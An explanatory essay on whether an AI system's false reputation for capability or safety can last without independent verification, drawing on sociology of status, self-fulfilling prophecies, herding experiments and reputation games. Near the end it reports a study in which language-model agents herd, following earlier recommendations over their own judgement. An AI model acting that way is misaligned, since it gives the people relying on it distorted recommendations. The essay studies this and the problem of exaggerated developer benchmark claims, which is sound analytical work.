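# Can an AI system keep a false reputation for capability or safety if nobody independent checks it?

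## The sociological claim and the argument it suggests about AI

In sociology, a person's status is a social position made up of how other people expect the person to behave and how they treat the person. Patients expect a doctor to know medicine, and they follow the doctor's advice. They do the same with an impostor who has a forged degree, until somebody finds out. Sociologists have generalized this to say that a person whose lie others accept holds the status that the lie supports for as long as the truth stays hidden.

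Something similar could happen with AI systems. The company that builds a system usually tests it and publishes the results, which buyers, journalists and governments then use to judge what the system can do and whether it is safe. Their view is the system's reputation, meaning what an audience believes about the system or its developer and relies on when deciding what to do. Some published results may be wrong. An argument from the sociology of status suggests that if nobody independent checks them, the system can indefinitely keep a reputation it does not deserve. Most steps in the argument look harmless, so they need careful checking.

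### Ascribed and achieved status

The vocabulary comes from *The Study of Man* by the American anthropologist Ralph Linton (1936), which defines a status as a position in a pattern of behaviour between people, such as that between employer and employee. Considered separately from the person who holds it, a status is "simply a collection of rights and duties". Linton compared it to the driver's seat of a car. The seat and its controls are the same for every driver, though one may drive very well and another very badly.

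Linton then asked how societies decide who holds each status. Training works best when it starts early, but talent tends to appear late, and nobody can tell at birth which child will make a good general. Societies therefore use two kinds of status. A society assigns an ascribed status by sex, age, family or caste, without regard to ability or effort, so training can begin in infancy. An achieved status requires some special quality, and people win it through competition and effort. Linton thought that most statuses in every society were ascribed, and that this did little harm, because almost any normal person can learn to perform almost any role adequately.

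Ascribed and achieved status are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Age is one of Linton's standard grounds for ascription, yet he also described puberty ceremonies that test a boy's learning and fortitude, and the group still regards a boy who fails as a child. The sociologist Irving Foladare discussed this ambiguity in a 1969 article, *A Clarification of "Ascribed Status" and "Achieved Status"*. The same status can be ascribed or achieved, depending on how a person acquired it. Simply Psychology's *Achieved Status* retells Foladare's example of religion, which is ascribed for a Catholic baptised in infancy but achieved for a convert.

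### The accepted lie

Encyclopedias credit Foladare's article with the claim that if a person lies about a biological fact or a social accomplishment, and others accept the lie and do not discover it, then, in the encyclopedia wording, "his status will be based on the lie". Others treat him as if the lie were true and expect him to behave accordingly. The arrangement works as long as these expectations remain stable, "even if they are illegitimately acquired, given that the truth is never discovered".

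Linton had already mentioned a case of this kind. The blog post *Ralph Linton (1936), Identity Politics, and the Concept of Ascribed Status* (albrt, 2026) reprints a passage in which he doubted that any man could run a syndicated advice column for the lovelorn without taking a woman's pen name. Readers would then think they were writing to a woman and give the answers the weight they gave to a woman's advice, even though the columnist was still a man.

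Part of the claim is true more or less by definition. If a status consists of expectations and treatment, and accepting a statement means believing it and acting on it, then people who accept a statement about someone's status will treat that person accordingly. No survey or experiment could show otherwise. It also matters little whether anyone lied. If the columnist's editor had misread a signature, the readers would have behaved in the same way. The claim requires only an accepted falsehood, meaning a false statement that the relevant audience believes and acts on.

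The claim is also conditional. It describes what happens while the truth stays hidden, but not how long it will stay hidden. In the same way, a doctor can correctly tell a patient that they will have no symptoms while an infection lies dormant, and the patient still won't know when to expect a fever.

The encyclopedia account classifies the claim under ascribed status, which is wrong for a lie about an accomplishment. A man who poses as the lost son of a duke falsely claims an ascribed status, because birth would have given the real son his rank whatever his talents. But an impostor with a forged medical degree falsely claims what Linton calls an achieved status. Patients defer to doctors because doctors have studied and passed examinations, so the impostor's patients do care about ability but have the facts wrong.

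The difference affects how a pretender might be exposed. If Linton was right that almost anyone can learn an ascribed role, then a man who falsely claims to be a duke's son can play the part perfectly, and only a record or a witness will expose him. Someone who falsely claims to be a violinist can also be exposed when he has to play the violin.

A reported AI capability resembles both an achieved status and an ascribed one. Like an achieved status, it refers to what a system can do. But the audience often grants it on the day of release, on the developer's word, before any outsider has tested the system, much as some people receive a title at birth. The sociologist Talcott Parsons observed in 1951, as albrt reports, that people often come to see an achieved status as a fixed attribute once somebody has recognised or credentialed it. Few patients, for example, recheck their doctor's competence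 at each appointment. The problem with AI is that the developer may be the one issuing the credential for its own system.

### How developers report what their systems can do

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. An AI system is one or more models plus other components, such as a chat interface. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses "evaluation" to mean a systematic assessment of how a model behaves in context. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains real problems from open-source software projects. The model writes a change to the code, automatic tests check whether the change works, and the score is the share of problems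 solved.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, to its source. The figure is the model's accuracy on the advanced portion of MATH-500, one version of the benchmark, within a collection of tests from the firm Artificial Analysis. A reader who sees only "0.994 on MATH" would not know this. Scores also depend on settings such as the wording of the prompt and the maximum length of an answer, and on the scaffold or harness, which is additional software that helps the model with the task.

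Scores usually reach the public through a release announcement and a longer document, the model card or system card, in which the developer reports its tests of capability and safety. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts the card for those two Anthropic products at more than 200 pages. That card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 1, opens with a capability claim, which is a statement of what a system can do. It states that the underlying model "advances the frontier in coding, knowledge work, and problem-solving". A few lines later it makes a safety claim, that the generally available version has extra safeguards against certain tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

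A safety claim is a statement that a system will not cause some harm, or that its developer has adequate safeguards. Evidence for it may include red-teaming, in which people search for inputs that make a system misbehave. The developer may also write a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

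Who ran the test matters a great deal to the question of false reputations. In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own system and reports the result. In a third-party evaluation, an outside body tests the system with whatever access it has. The data behind *Evaluation Cards* also include a label for collaborative results.

A third-party evaluation may not be independent. Reuel and colleagues found 20 sources in which a developer reported results for its own models and for those of other developers, and they labelled the results for other developers' models third-party. The label is correct, but a company that tests a competitor is hardly neutral. An outside tester may also work under a contract that lets the developer withhold the report. Independent verification is stricter because it requires a third-party check that could have shown the claim false and whose result the developer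 cannot suppress. An audit is a broader, structured outside examination of a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the sociological claim turns into an argument about AI.

1. Status depends on what the relevant audience accepts, not on what is true.
2. A status that rests on a falsehood is stable while the falsehood stays undiscovered.
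3. An AI system's reputation is a status of this kind.
4. Without independent verification, a falsehood about an AI system stays undiscovered.

Conclusion: if nobody independent checks it, a false AI reputation can persist indefinitely.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, and there is little to dispute in it. The one complication is that belief sometimes changes the facts. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, so a statement that was false when people accepted it may become true.

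Premise 2 is a little stronger than it may seem. A status may exist at a given moment because people accept a falsehood, but that does not make it stable. A reputation can fade or lose its value even if nobody learns the truth, for example because a rival releases a better product.

There is decent evidence for premise 3. Reuel and colleagues say that end users commonly rely on reported results when deciding whether to adopt an AI system, partly because doing so requires no computation. They extend the point to policymakers, and note that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to identify models that pose systemic risk. Ganhotra (2026) observes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI laboratories promote new models with benchmark scores and that companies use the same scores to choose their programming tools. So reported results shape how people treat a system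 and what they expect of it.

Still, Linton's account does not fit AI perfectly, because a model does not have rights and duties in the sense that an attorney does. But people do form expectations of a model and treat it accordingly. For example, a company gives a model access to its code because it expects competent work. The reputation also belongs to both the model and its developer, and the developer lasts longer. Anthropic issued the system card for Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and the one for its successor, Fable 5.1, twelve weeks later, on September 1. A false belief about a single model may need to last only a few months before the model stops mattering, while the developer's reputation could be false for years.

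Only Premise 4 gives a reason to think that a falsehood will stay hidden. The other premises concern what happens while it does. A claim is unverified if no independent party has checked it, and a falsehood is undiscovered if the audience that relies on it does not know it is false. The two ideas are easily confused. According to Premise 4, a falsehood that is unverified will also be undiscovered, but this cannot be true in every case. Customers may find that the system fails at the work they bought it for, an employee may talk, or the developer may correct its own figures. The conclusion depends on how often such things happen and for which kinds of claim, which is an empirical question.

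Even if premise 4 were true without exception, the conclusion would hold only for as long as nobody checks. A test that nobody ran this year may happen next year if someone funds it or a law requires it. "Indefinitely" therefore means "with no fixed end" rather than "forever".

### Lies, exaggerations, errors and unverified truths

The original claim is about lies, but people can form a wrong impression of an AI system without anyone lying, and a claim that nobody has checked may be true. There are four cases to distinguish.

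A developer's false claim is a lie only if the developer knows the claim is false. The AI counterpart of the forged degree is a company announcing that its model solves 80 per cent of the problems in a benchmark when its managers have seen that it solves 60 per cent.

Exaggeration is harder to identify, because every number in it can be correct. ARC Prize, the organisation behind a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. According to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), the model scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's own harness and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's. A developer who quoted only the higher figure and let readers credit it entirely to the model would be exaggerating. Someone who repeated the test with the same harness would confirm the number and might miss the exaggeration.

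Honest errors do get corrected in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally gave the wrong setting for Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business. Several figures were also labelled Mythos instead of Fable. The company corrected both mistakes two days after publication. In April, it had taken one day to remove a quotation from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview because the words came from Claude Opus 4.6. These errors are small, and the changelogs do not record who noticed them. The corrections still count against premise 4 in its universal form, unless an independent check prompted every one.

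A less visible honest error occurs when the developer reports the score correctly but the benchmark itself is faulty. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Ganhotra treats the reversal as the most visible instance of problems that researchers had reported for years, such as mistakes in the answer key and contamination, which means that test material had entered the models' training text. Even if a developer published a contaminated score accurately and in good faith, readers who took it as a measure of programming skill could form a false belief, and by premise 1 the model would have had the corresponding status.

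In the remaining case, the claim is true but unverified. Suppose a second company's model solves 70 per cent of the problems, the company announces that figure, and nobody outside it repeats the test. The model's reputation could last for years because there is no falsehood to discover. On the day of release, a buyer who had only the two announcements would rank this model below the one whose managers announced 80 per cent.

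## What acceptance can make true and what it cannot

A buyer who believes a false benchmark score may sign a contract and pay real money. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) calls the general principle a theorem and credits it to the sociologist W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." A woman who mistakes the sound of her cat for a burglar will call the police, and they will come.

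The Thomas theorem supports premise 1, that status depends on what the audience accepts. But the theorem concerns only the consequences of a belief. Someone who wrongly believes there is a burglar in the kitchen may call the police, but their arrival doesn't make the belief true. Some beliefs do become true because people hold them. If beliefs about AI systems worked that way, a false reputation would become true, leaving no error to discover.

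### Beliefs that come true because people hold them

Merton imagines a solvent bank in 1932, the Last National Bank. A rumour spreads that it is about to fail, and depositors queue to withdraw their savings. Like any bank, it has lent out much of their money and cannot repay everyone at once, so it fails within two days. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning a belief that is false "in the beginning" but leads people to act in ways that make it true. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the bank's failure as proof that he was right. By contrast, astronomers' predictions about Halley's comet do not affect its orbit.

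*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) sets a stricter test. Suppose a teacher believes that a pupil is gifted and gives her harder work and more encouragement, and she does well. The belief fulfilled itself only if she would have done worse had the teacher thought her mediocre. An improvement that the teacher sees because he expects it does not count. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what happened and think the belief was true from the start. The test is useful for AI because a user who expects brilliant answers may rate mediocre ones generously, which improves the model's reputation without improving its ability.

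Real bank runs only partly fit Merton's story. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. Most of these runs did not end in failure. Banks in the financially weakest tenth had a 59 per cent chance of failing if they suffered a run, while those in the strongest tenth seldom failed.

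The closest match to the Last National Bank is a group of 53 runs that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion. Only 11 per cent of these runs ended in failure, all at weak or fraudulent banks. Sound banks survived by paying depositors, raising money from their owners, or borrowing from other banks. Some suspended withdrawals while an examiner checked the books. False rumours could therefore ruin banks, but rarely sound ones, and an outside inspection was one way to stop a run.

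### Facts that exist by agreement

Money depends on belief in a different way. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the American philosopher John Searle distinguished brute facts from institutional facts. Brute facts, such as the distance from the earth to the sun, exist independently of human institutions. Institutional facts, such as a piece of paper being a twenty-dollar bill, depend on those institutions.

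Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, uses a story about a wall to explain how such facts arise. A community builds a wall around its dwellings, and at first it keeps people out because it is hard to cross. Over the years it decays into a line of stones, but everybody still accepts that they must not cross the line. The stones now keep people out only because people accept them as a boundary. Searle calls this a status function, a function that a person or object can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. He writes the rule as "X counts as Y in context C", as when a certain kind of printed paper counts as money in the United States. The status carries rights and duties. The owner of a house, for example, has authority over it and must pay the taxes on it.

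This seems to fully support the sociological claim. If a status exists because people accept it, then an impostor whom everyone accepts as a doctor would seem to be one. The philosopher Barry Smith raised this difficulty in *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange with Searle about Searle's book (Smith and Searle, 2003). Smith imagined a forger who floods Albania with fake dollars that everyone there accepts, and a murderer who destroys the property records and convinces everyone that he owns his victim's house. The murderer could say, "I count as the owner; but I am not the owner."

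Searle replied that people also accept criteria for what makes a dollar or a boundary real, and that these criteria should prevail over what people do in a particular case. By this reasoning, Albanians who take a forged dollar are mistaken by their own standards.

Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, states the idea more exactly. Something belongs to an institutional kind, such as money, if and only if there is a set of conditions for which two things hold:

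1. The community collectively accepts that anything meeting the conditions is money.
2. The thing in question meets them.

The community's acceptance is what makes the conditions sufficient, so it cannot be wrong about them, though it can be wrong about whether a particular object meets them. Americans could easily discover that one of their notes was counterfeit, but not that genuine notes from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing had never been money.

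Some statuses depend on people accepting that a particular individual has them. *Money on My Mind* (Guala, Noyes and Keil, 2025) gives the example of a football captain. If the whole team regards a player as its captain, she is the captain, and there may be no further fact for the team to get wrong. If an AI system's reputation worked this way, it could never be false.

### A forged banknote and two unlicensed doctors

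Treatment is how people behave towards the holder of a status. Entitlement is whether the holder meets the accepted conditions for that status, and ability is what the holder can do, whatever anybody believes. The three tend to go together in an honest case and diverge when somebody is deceived.

| Case | Treatment | Entitlement | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected forged banknote | Shops accept it | None | None needed, apart from looking genuine |
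| Unlicensed doctor who treats patients well | Patients follow her advice | None | Good |
| Unlicensed doctor who treats patients badly | Patients follow his advice | None | Poor |

By Thomasson's definition, the forged note is not money even if nobody ever finds out. Guala and colleagues describe a competing, functional view on which an object is money if people use it as money, as prisoners do with cigarettes. On that view, a forged note that circulates for fifty years is arguably money. The disagreement has little practical importance until a bank inspects the note and confiscates it without compensation. Until then, the note buys as much bread as a real one, because a note's physical structure matters very little as long as people accept it. A false belief about the note therefore causes no trouble in use, which makes the forged note an ideal case for the sociological claim.

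Acceptance alone does not make someone able to treat patients. Suppose two unlicensed doctors have forged certificates, and their patients trust them equally. One trained for years in another country but never passed the local examinations, while the other learned medicine from television. A child with bacterial pneumonia will probably get the right antibiotic from the first doctor and may die in the care of the second.

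The two doctors are also vulnerable to different checks. Anyone who looks them up in the medical register will find that neither is licensed, but won't learn which of them is dangerous. Someone who compares their patients' recoveries might expose the bad doctor but conclude that the good one is a legitimate member of the profession.

The patients' belief has some effect on their health. Biggs reports a meta-analysis of experiments in which researchers gave people a placebo and told them it was an effective painkiller. It reduced their pain by 0.85 standard deviations on average, a large effect. In conventional clinical trials, where patients know they might receive a placebo, the reduction was only 0.27. So some of the bad doctor's patients will feel better because they trust him, and they may recommend him to their friends. Biggs thinks useless remedies have survived partly for this reason.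 But the evidence is compelling only for pain, depression and anxiety, where the outcome is mostly how the patient feels, and trusting the doctor can't replace an antibiotic.

### Four claims about an AI system

The same distinctions apply to claims about AI. Suppose a developer describes a system that looks for tumours in X-rays as "approved for hospital use" and "the market leader", and says that it "solves 90 per cent of these tasks" and "will not cause missed diagnoses". Acceptance affects each of these claims differently.

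"Approved for hospital use" describes what a system is permitted to do, and acceptance partly makes it true. If a regulator's signature legally counts as approval, the regulator makes the system approved by signing. Hospitals can't approve a system by using it, so if the developer forges the certificate, the system remains unapproved even if every hospital in the country installs it.

The approval's status is less clear if the regulator signs because the developer supplied false test results. The approval might stand until the regulator withdraws it, or the law might treat it as void. Thomasson discusses a similar point by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that legal concepts always allow for exceptions of this kind, such as when someone signs a contract under duress. Whether or not the approval is valid, it does not make the system better at finding tumours.

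"Market leader" can become true because people believe it, at least if it means the product with the most customers. A hospital manager who thinks that everyone else uses a system may choose it because trained staff will be easier to hire. If enough managers reason this way, the system will become the market leader. This passes Biggs's test if the managers would otherwise have bought something else and they take the sales as a sign that the system was leading all along. In an experiment with false popularity rankings, songs gained listeners in much the same way. But "leader" can also suggest that the product is the best, and sales cannot make that true.

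The claim that a model "solves 90 per cent of these tasks" is about its ability. People choose the tasks and decide what counts as a solution, but once they have done so, their beliefs about the model don't affect how many tasks it solves. If everybody believes that it solves 90 per cent and it solves 60 per cent, everybody is wrong. OpenAI's retirement of the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified changed how much weight people gave to the scores, but not how many tests any model had passed.

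People who believe in a model may well get more out of it, because they write longer instructions and let it try again when it fails. But if the original claim was that the model solves 90 per cent of the tasks in one attempt, solving 90 per cent in five attempts does not make that claim true.

"Will not cause missed diagnoses" is a safety claim, and belief cannot make it true either, although it can make it false. Merton mentions in a footnote the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because of how it changes people's behaviour. Suppose the X-ray system overlooks one tumour in fifty, but a radiologist also reads every scan and catches what the system missed. As long as she works there, the system causes no missed diagnoses. Then the hospital's managers let her go because they believe the system is safe without a second reader. The tumours it overlooks now go undiagnosed, so their belief has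 made the claim false. Safety claims are also harder to test than scores, so the managers may not learn of their mistake for a long time.

### Can a false reputation pay for the real ability?

The argument so far assumes that the system's ability is fixed, and a defender of the sociological claim could reply that in practice it is not. A company with an inflated reputation can attract investors, talented engineers and customers whose use of the product supplies data. With their help, it may train a model that really solves 90 per cent of the tasks. Likewise, the bad doctor could become a good one after practising on trusting patients for ten years.

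This is the best argument that belief can create ability, and some evidence supports the mechanism. In experiments on teachers' expectations, researchers chose pupils at random and told their teachers that these pupils had unusual potential. Biggs cites a meta-analysis of such experiments that used IQ tests. Under the most favourable conditions, the chosen pupils scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others, which put 63 per cent of them above the other group's median. Expectations that were too high also seemed to have more effect than those that were too low.

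So an undeserved reputation can produce some real improvement. The effect was modest, though, and other research suggests that it fades over the following years instead of growing. The size of the effect in schools can't be applied to AI companies, because a billion dollars may do more for a model than encouragement does for a pupil. But the pupils improved because their teachers acted on the false belief in ways that helped them, and investors' money does not necessarily improve a model.

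Charles Ponzi's investment scheme shows how acceptance can fail to make a claim true. In 1920, Ponzi promised people in Boston a 50 per cent profit in 45 days, supposedly from trading international postal coupons. By Biggs's account, the amount invested quadrupled every month, and about twenty thousand people invested in July alone. The early investors did receive their profits, and many told their friends. The claim must have looked well confirmed to them. But Ponzi made no attempt to trade the coupons. He used the money his reputation brought in to pay earlier investors, which made the reputation look deserved. The scheme collapsed a few weeks after he stopped taking deposits.

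The reputation created by a false capability claim can bring in resources that make the claim true, but only if the developer spends them on improving the system, the ability is one that more resources can produce, and the improvement arrives before customers and investors leave.

Finally, the ability must be one that the developer would not have achieved without the false belief. This condition is easy to forget because AI models improve quickly. A score that a company falsely claimed in March may be ordinary by December, even among companies that never exaggerated. In that case, the developer claimed the ability early, but the false reputation did not help produce it.

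Even if all the conditions hold, the claim was false when the developer made it. Suppose a software company reads in March that a model solves 90 per cent of a certain kind of task. It gives the model 1,000 of these tasks, expecting 900 solutions, and gets 600. If the developer releases a model in December that meets the advertised standard, the company will still have gone without the other 300 solutions for months. The December model is probably also a different model, so the March claim is probably still false, although a similar claim about the new model would be true.

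A forecast such as "Our model will solve 90 per cent of these tasks by December" is different, because investors who believe it can help to make it true. A developer who says the model "solves" the tasks, but means that it will solve them if investors provide the money, is presenting a forecast as a report. If the funding does produce the ability, the developer can, like Merton's prophet, cite the outcome as proof that the claim was right from the beginning.

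### How much of the sociological claim carries over

Premise 1 is true of treatment, which depends on what people accept. It is only partly true of entitlement, since people can agree on the conditions for a status and be wrong about who meets them. It is not true of ability. Premise 3, that an AI system's reputation is a status of this kind, holds in the same limited sense. A hospital will buy the X-ray system, train its staff to use it and perhaps dismiss a radiologist, all because of the system's reputation. The number of tumours the hospital then misses will depend on how well the system reads X-rays and who checks its work.

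This makes a false reputation for capability harder to sustain than the false value of a forged banknote. The note can pass through a thousand shops and work as money in each one. A model that is said to solve 90 per cent of its tasks but solves only 60 per cent will fail four times in ten, and each failure is evidence that somebody might notice.

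## Whether a false reputation stays stable

According to premise 2, a status based on a falsehood is stable as long as nobody discovers the falsehood. Two sociologists tested this with pop songs by planting a falsehood, telling nobody, and seeing how long it lasted.

### A music chart turned upside down

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) describes an online market in which 12,207 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without seeing what others had downloaded, which showed how appealing each song was on its own. Others saw the songs ranked by popularity, with each song's download count. In two of the markets with rankings, the researchers let a ranking form and then reversed it, swapping the places and download counts of the first and last songs, the second and 47th, and so on. After that, each real download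 added to the counts.

For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense. But the very best songs eventually recovered, even though they had started again at the bottom of a long page. The reversal also made popularity match appeal less closely across the market and reduced the total number of downloads.

The best songs recovered without anyone exposing the swap. People scrolled down, heard a good song and downloaded it, and these downloads gradually corrected the chart. So a false status can wear away even if nobody discovers the falsehood behind it, which premise 2 does not allow for.

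An earlier experiment with the same kind of market helps explain the recovery. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed its data on 14,000 users and separated the decision to try a song from the decision to download it. Popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after listening to it. A high place on a leaderboard may similarly get an AI model onto a company's shortlist. Whether the company keeps the model would then depend on the trial, provided the people running it can tell good work from bad.

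### When a false lead shrinks

Salganik and Watts ended their experiment while the songs were still changing rank, so it could not show where the ranking would have settled. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt (2019) worked out what an inferior option needs to keep its lead. Suppose people choose one after another between an inferior option A and a better option B, and each can see the earlier choices. A can lock in its lead only if the chance that the next person picks A is at least as large as A's share of past choices.

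If 80 per cent of people so far have chosen A, at least 80 per cent of newcomers must also choose it to keep its share from falling. If only 70 per cent do, A's share falls, the next newcomers see a weaker signal, and the share falls further. A's lead can therefore shrink even while most newcomers still choose it.

In van de Rijt's example, only 15 per cent of people would choose A without knowing what others chose. By chance, 95 per cent of the first group choose it. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and to the crowd's choices, 55 per cent will choose A, halfway between 15 and 95. After two groups of equal size, A's share is 75 per cent, the average of 95 and 55. Only 45 per cent of the third group then choose A, halfway between 15 and 75, so for the first time most newcomers choose B. If the pattern continues, A's share of all choices drops below half with the seventh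 group.

The same arithmetic shows that correction can be slow. As long as people give any weight to their own taste, A's share drifts back towards 15 per cent. If they weigh their own taste and the crowd's choices equally, A loses half of its undeserved share by the time five groups have chosen. If they give the crowd nine tenths of the weight, the same loss takes more than a thousand groups. The false lead is still unstable in theory, but the product could be off the market before anyone noticed the difference.

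Real people seem to give the crowd much less weight than that. Van de Rijt reanalysed six studies in which researchers had made an inferior or equal option look popular. The table gives some of the results. A lock-in would require the figure on the right to be at least as large as the one to its left.

| Task | Earlier choices for the worse option | Next choices for the worse option |
|---|---|---|
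| Matching the length of a line, everyone else wrong | 100% | 37% |
| The same, with one person right | 87.5% | 9% |
| Guessing which urn a ball came from | 90% | 77% |
| The same, with a smaller majority wrong | 64% | 57% |
| Rating a wine tainted with vinegar | 88% | 17% |

The lines come from Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, which are famous as evidence that people will conform to an obvious mistake. More than a third conformed when everyone else gave the wrong answer, but most of them stopped when just one other person answered correctly.

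In the urn experiment, each participant privately saw one ball and knew what everybody before them had guessed. After several identical guesses, a rational participant should ignore their own ball and copy the others. The next person should do the same, so everyone after them can repeat an early mistake. Economists call this an information cascade. In practice, participants trusted their own ball more than they should have, even though they were paid for correct guesses, and this gave the group a way to correct early mistakes.

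Van de Rijt also reexamined the reversed music charts. In 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, the swap had promoted the less appealing song, and in every one of those pairs the false lead shrank. Between the songs that had been at the very top and bottom, the better song led among later participants by 99 downloads to 58 in one market and by 75 to 74 in the other. This is compatible with what Salganik and Watts reported. The false counts did bring the weaker songs real downloads, but not enough to sustain their false lead.

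To observe a full correction, van de Rijt recruited 5,068 people online and gave them seven choices between pairs of things such as wallpapers, pieces of music and ideas for helping the environment. Without social information, between 31 and 41 per cent chose the less popular item in each pair. Other participants saw false counts that gave this item 100 votes or more and its rival fewer than 10, a lead of about 93 per cent. The first hundred people to see these counts chose the less popular item about half the time. Later participants preferred its rival, which ended with a stable majority in all seven cases.

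The starting lead in that experiment was small in absolute terms. Researchers invented a little over a hundred votes for each item, and roughly 3,500 people then made real choices. A product with a million invented votes would keep its apparent lead for much longer, even if every new customer preferred a competitor.

### What the correction depends on

Van de Rijt's argument applies only under certain conditions:

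- People can judge quality for themselves, even if they are unsure.
- They choose one at a time and can see what others have chosen.
- They can find and try an unpopular option.
- Popularity does not make an option more valuable.
- Nobody punishes people who disagree with the majority.

Buyers of AI systems often meet some of these conditions and not others. Anyone with a web browser can try several chatbots in an afternoon, but a hospital can't easily try several systems for reading X-rays. The hospital may also prefer the popular system because staff who already know it are easier to hire. A manager may also get more blame if an obscure product fails than if the market leader does.

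The most important condition is that people can judge quality. Van de Rijt defines the better option as the one most people would choose without knowing what others chose. The self-correcting process therefore shifts popularity towards what people would choose on their own, and that choice may be wrong. Suppose one X-ray system draws neat outlines and writes confident reports but misses more tumours than its rival. If most managers would prefer it after a demonstration, it is the better system by this definition, and the process will shift popularity towards it.

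Restricted access can also prevent a correction. In another version of the experiment, participants could choose only between options that two earlier participants had picked. If both had picked the same one, the software selected it for them. The inferior option locked in for two of the seven questions. In one of these, about the environmental ideas, 31 per cent had chosen the inferior idea on their own, and 55 per cent did so here. The share rose because many participants never had the chance to choose the alternative, not because they had become more conformist.

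A platform that mostly shows people what is already popular may have a similar effect. *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks* (2026) simulates competing channels whose popularity depends on social contagion, the platform's promotion of popular channels, and quality. In one simulation, social contagion and promotion each had a weight of 0.45, and quality had a weight of 0.10. Some low-quality channels became very popular because the platform amplified their early advantage. The weights are assumptions, so the simulation shows only that this outcome is possible.

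People may also correct unfairly low ratings more readily than inflated ones. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, Muchnik and colleagues took more than 100,000 comments on a website and gave a random selection of them a fake positive or negative vote. The fake positive votes attracted more positive votes. The fake negative votes attracted more votes of both kinds, and the positive ones roughly made up for the damage. If buyers treat AI products in the same way, an inflated reputation will last longer than an unfairly low one.

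Some software developers buy stars to make their projects look popular on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users can give a project a star, and many programmers use the number of stars to decide which software to trust. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for suspicious patterns, such as groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within a short time. The search found about 6 million suspected fake stars across 18,617 projects with fake-star campaigns. The fake stars helped promote a project for less than two months and then became a liability.

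That fits the experiments well, since programmers can download the software and read the code. But a dishonest seller may need only two months. Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived malware, which achieves its purpose once a victim installs it. AI projects were among the main types in the rest, and a start-up that impresses an investor with its stars in the first month will already have the money when the effect wears off. Undetected campaigns may also have lasted longer than the ones in the data.

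The audience for a reputation may also consist of AI systems, for example when software agents recommend products or evaluate one another's work. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the music experiment with agents built on 13 language models. Each agent picked four of 48 song titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. When agents could see earlier recommendations, their choices moved further from their independent judgement than people's had, on average nine times as far when the titles were in random order and four times as far when the most popular came first. The first 30 agents' choices usually predicted a song's later success better than its appeal did, and agents were worse than people at correcting a bad start.

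The comparison with people is rough, because the people heard music and the agents only read words. More capable models also herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the titles appeared in order of popularity. The strongest models of late 2026 may therefore herd less than most of those in the experiment. But the agents had to pick songs by title alone, and a title gives little idea of the lyrics. Even a very capable agent might follow the crowd with so little other information.

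### Why a reputation wears away in theory

Unlike a song in a chart, a company can protect its reputation by behaving well when it matters most. Economists study this with games in which a firm deals with a long series of customers. In one example from Mailath and Samuelson's *Reputations in Repeated Games* (2013), the firm chooses between high and low effort, and each customer chooses between a customised and a standard product. The first number in each cell is the firm's gain and the second is the customer's.

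| | Customised product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm always gains one extra point from low effort. The customer should buy the customised product only if she thinks high effort is at least as likely as low effort. If the firm and customer deal only once, the firm will choose low effort, the customer will expect this, and each will get one point.

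Now suppose customers think there is a small chance that the firm is committed, meaning that it always makes high effort. An ordinary firm can imitate a committed one until customers believe it is committed. If the firm is patient enough, it can expect to average close to two points a round, so a false reputation for commitment is worth having.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that it can't do so permanently. Their theorem covers a firm whose type never changes and customers who can see the whole public record and update their beliefs correctly. It also needs three assumptions:

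1. Customers see results that depend partly on luck, so any result is possible whether the firm made an effort or not.
2. With enough results, customers could work out from the frequencies how the firm has been behaving.
3. Customers have one best response to a committed firm, and an ordinary firm that expected this response would prefer to behave differently.

Under these assumptions, if the firm is ordinary, customers will eventually learn this with probability 1. This is true in every Nash equilibrium, a situation where nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy.

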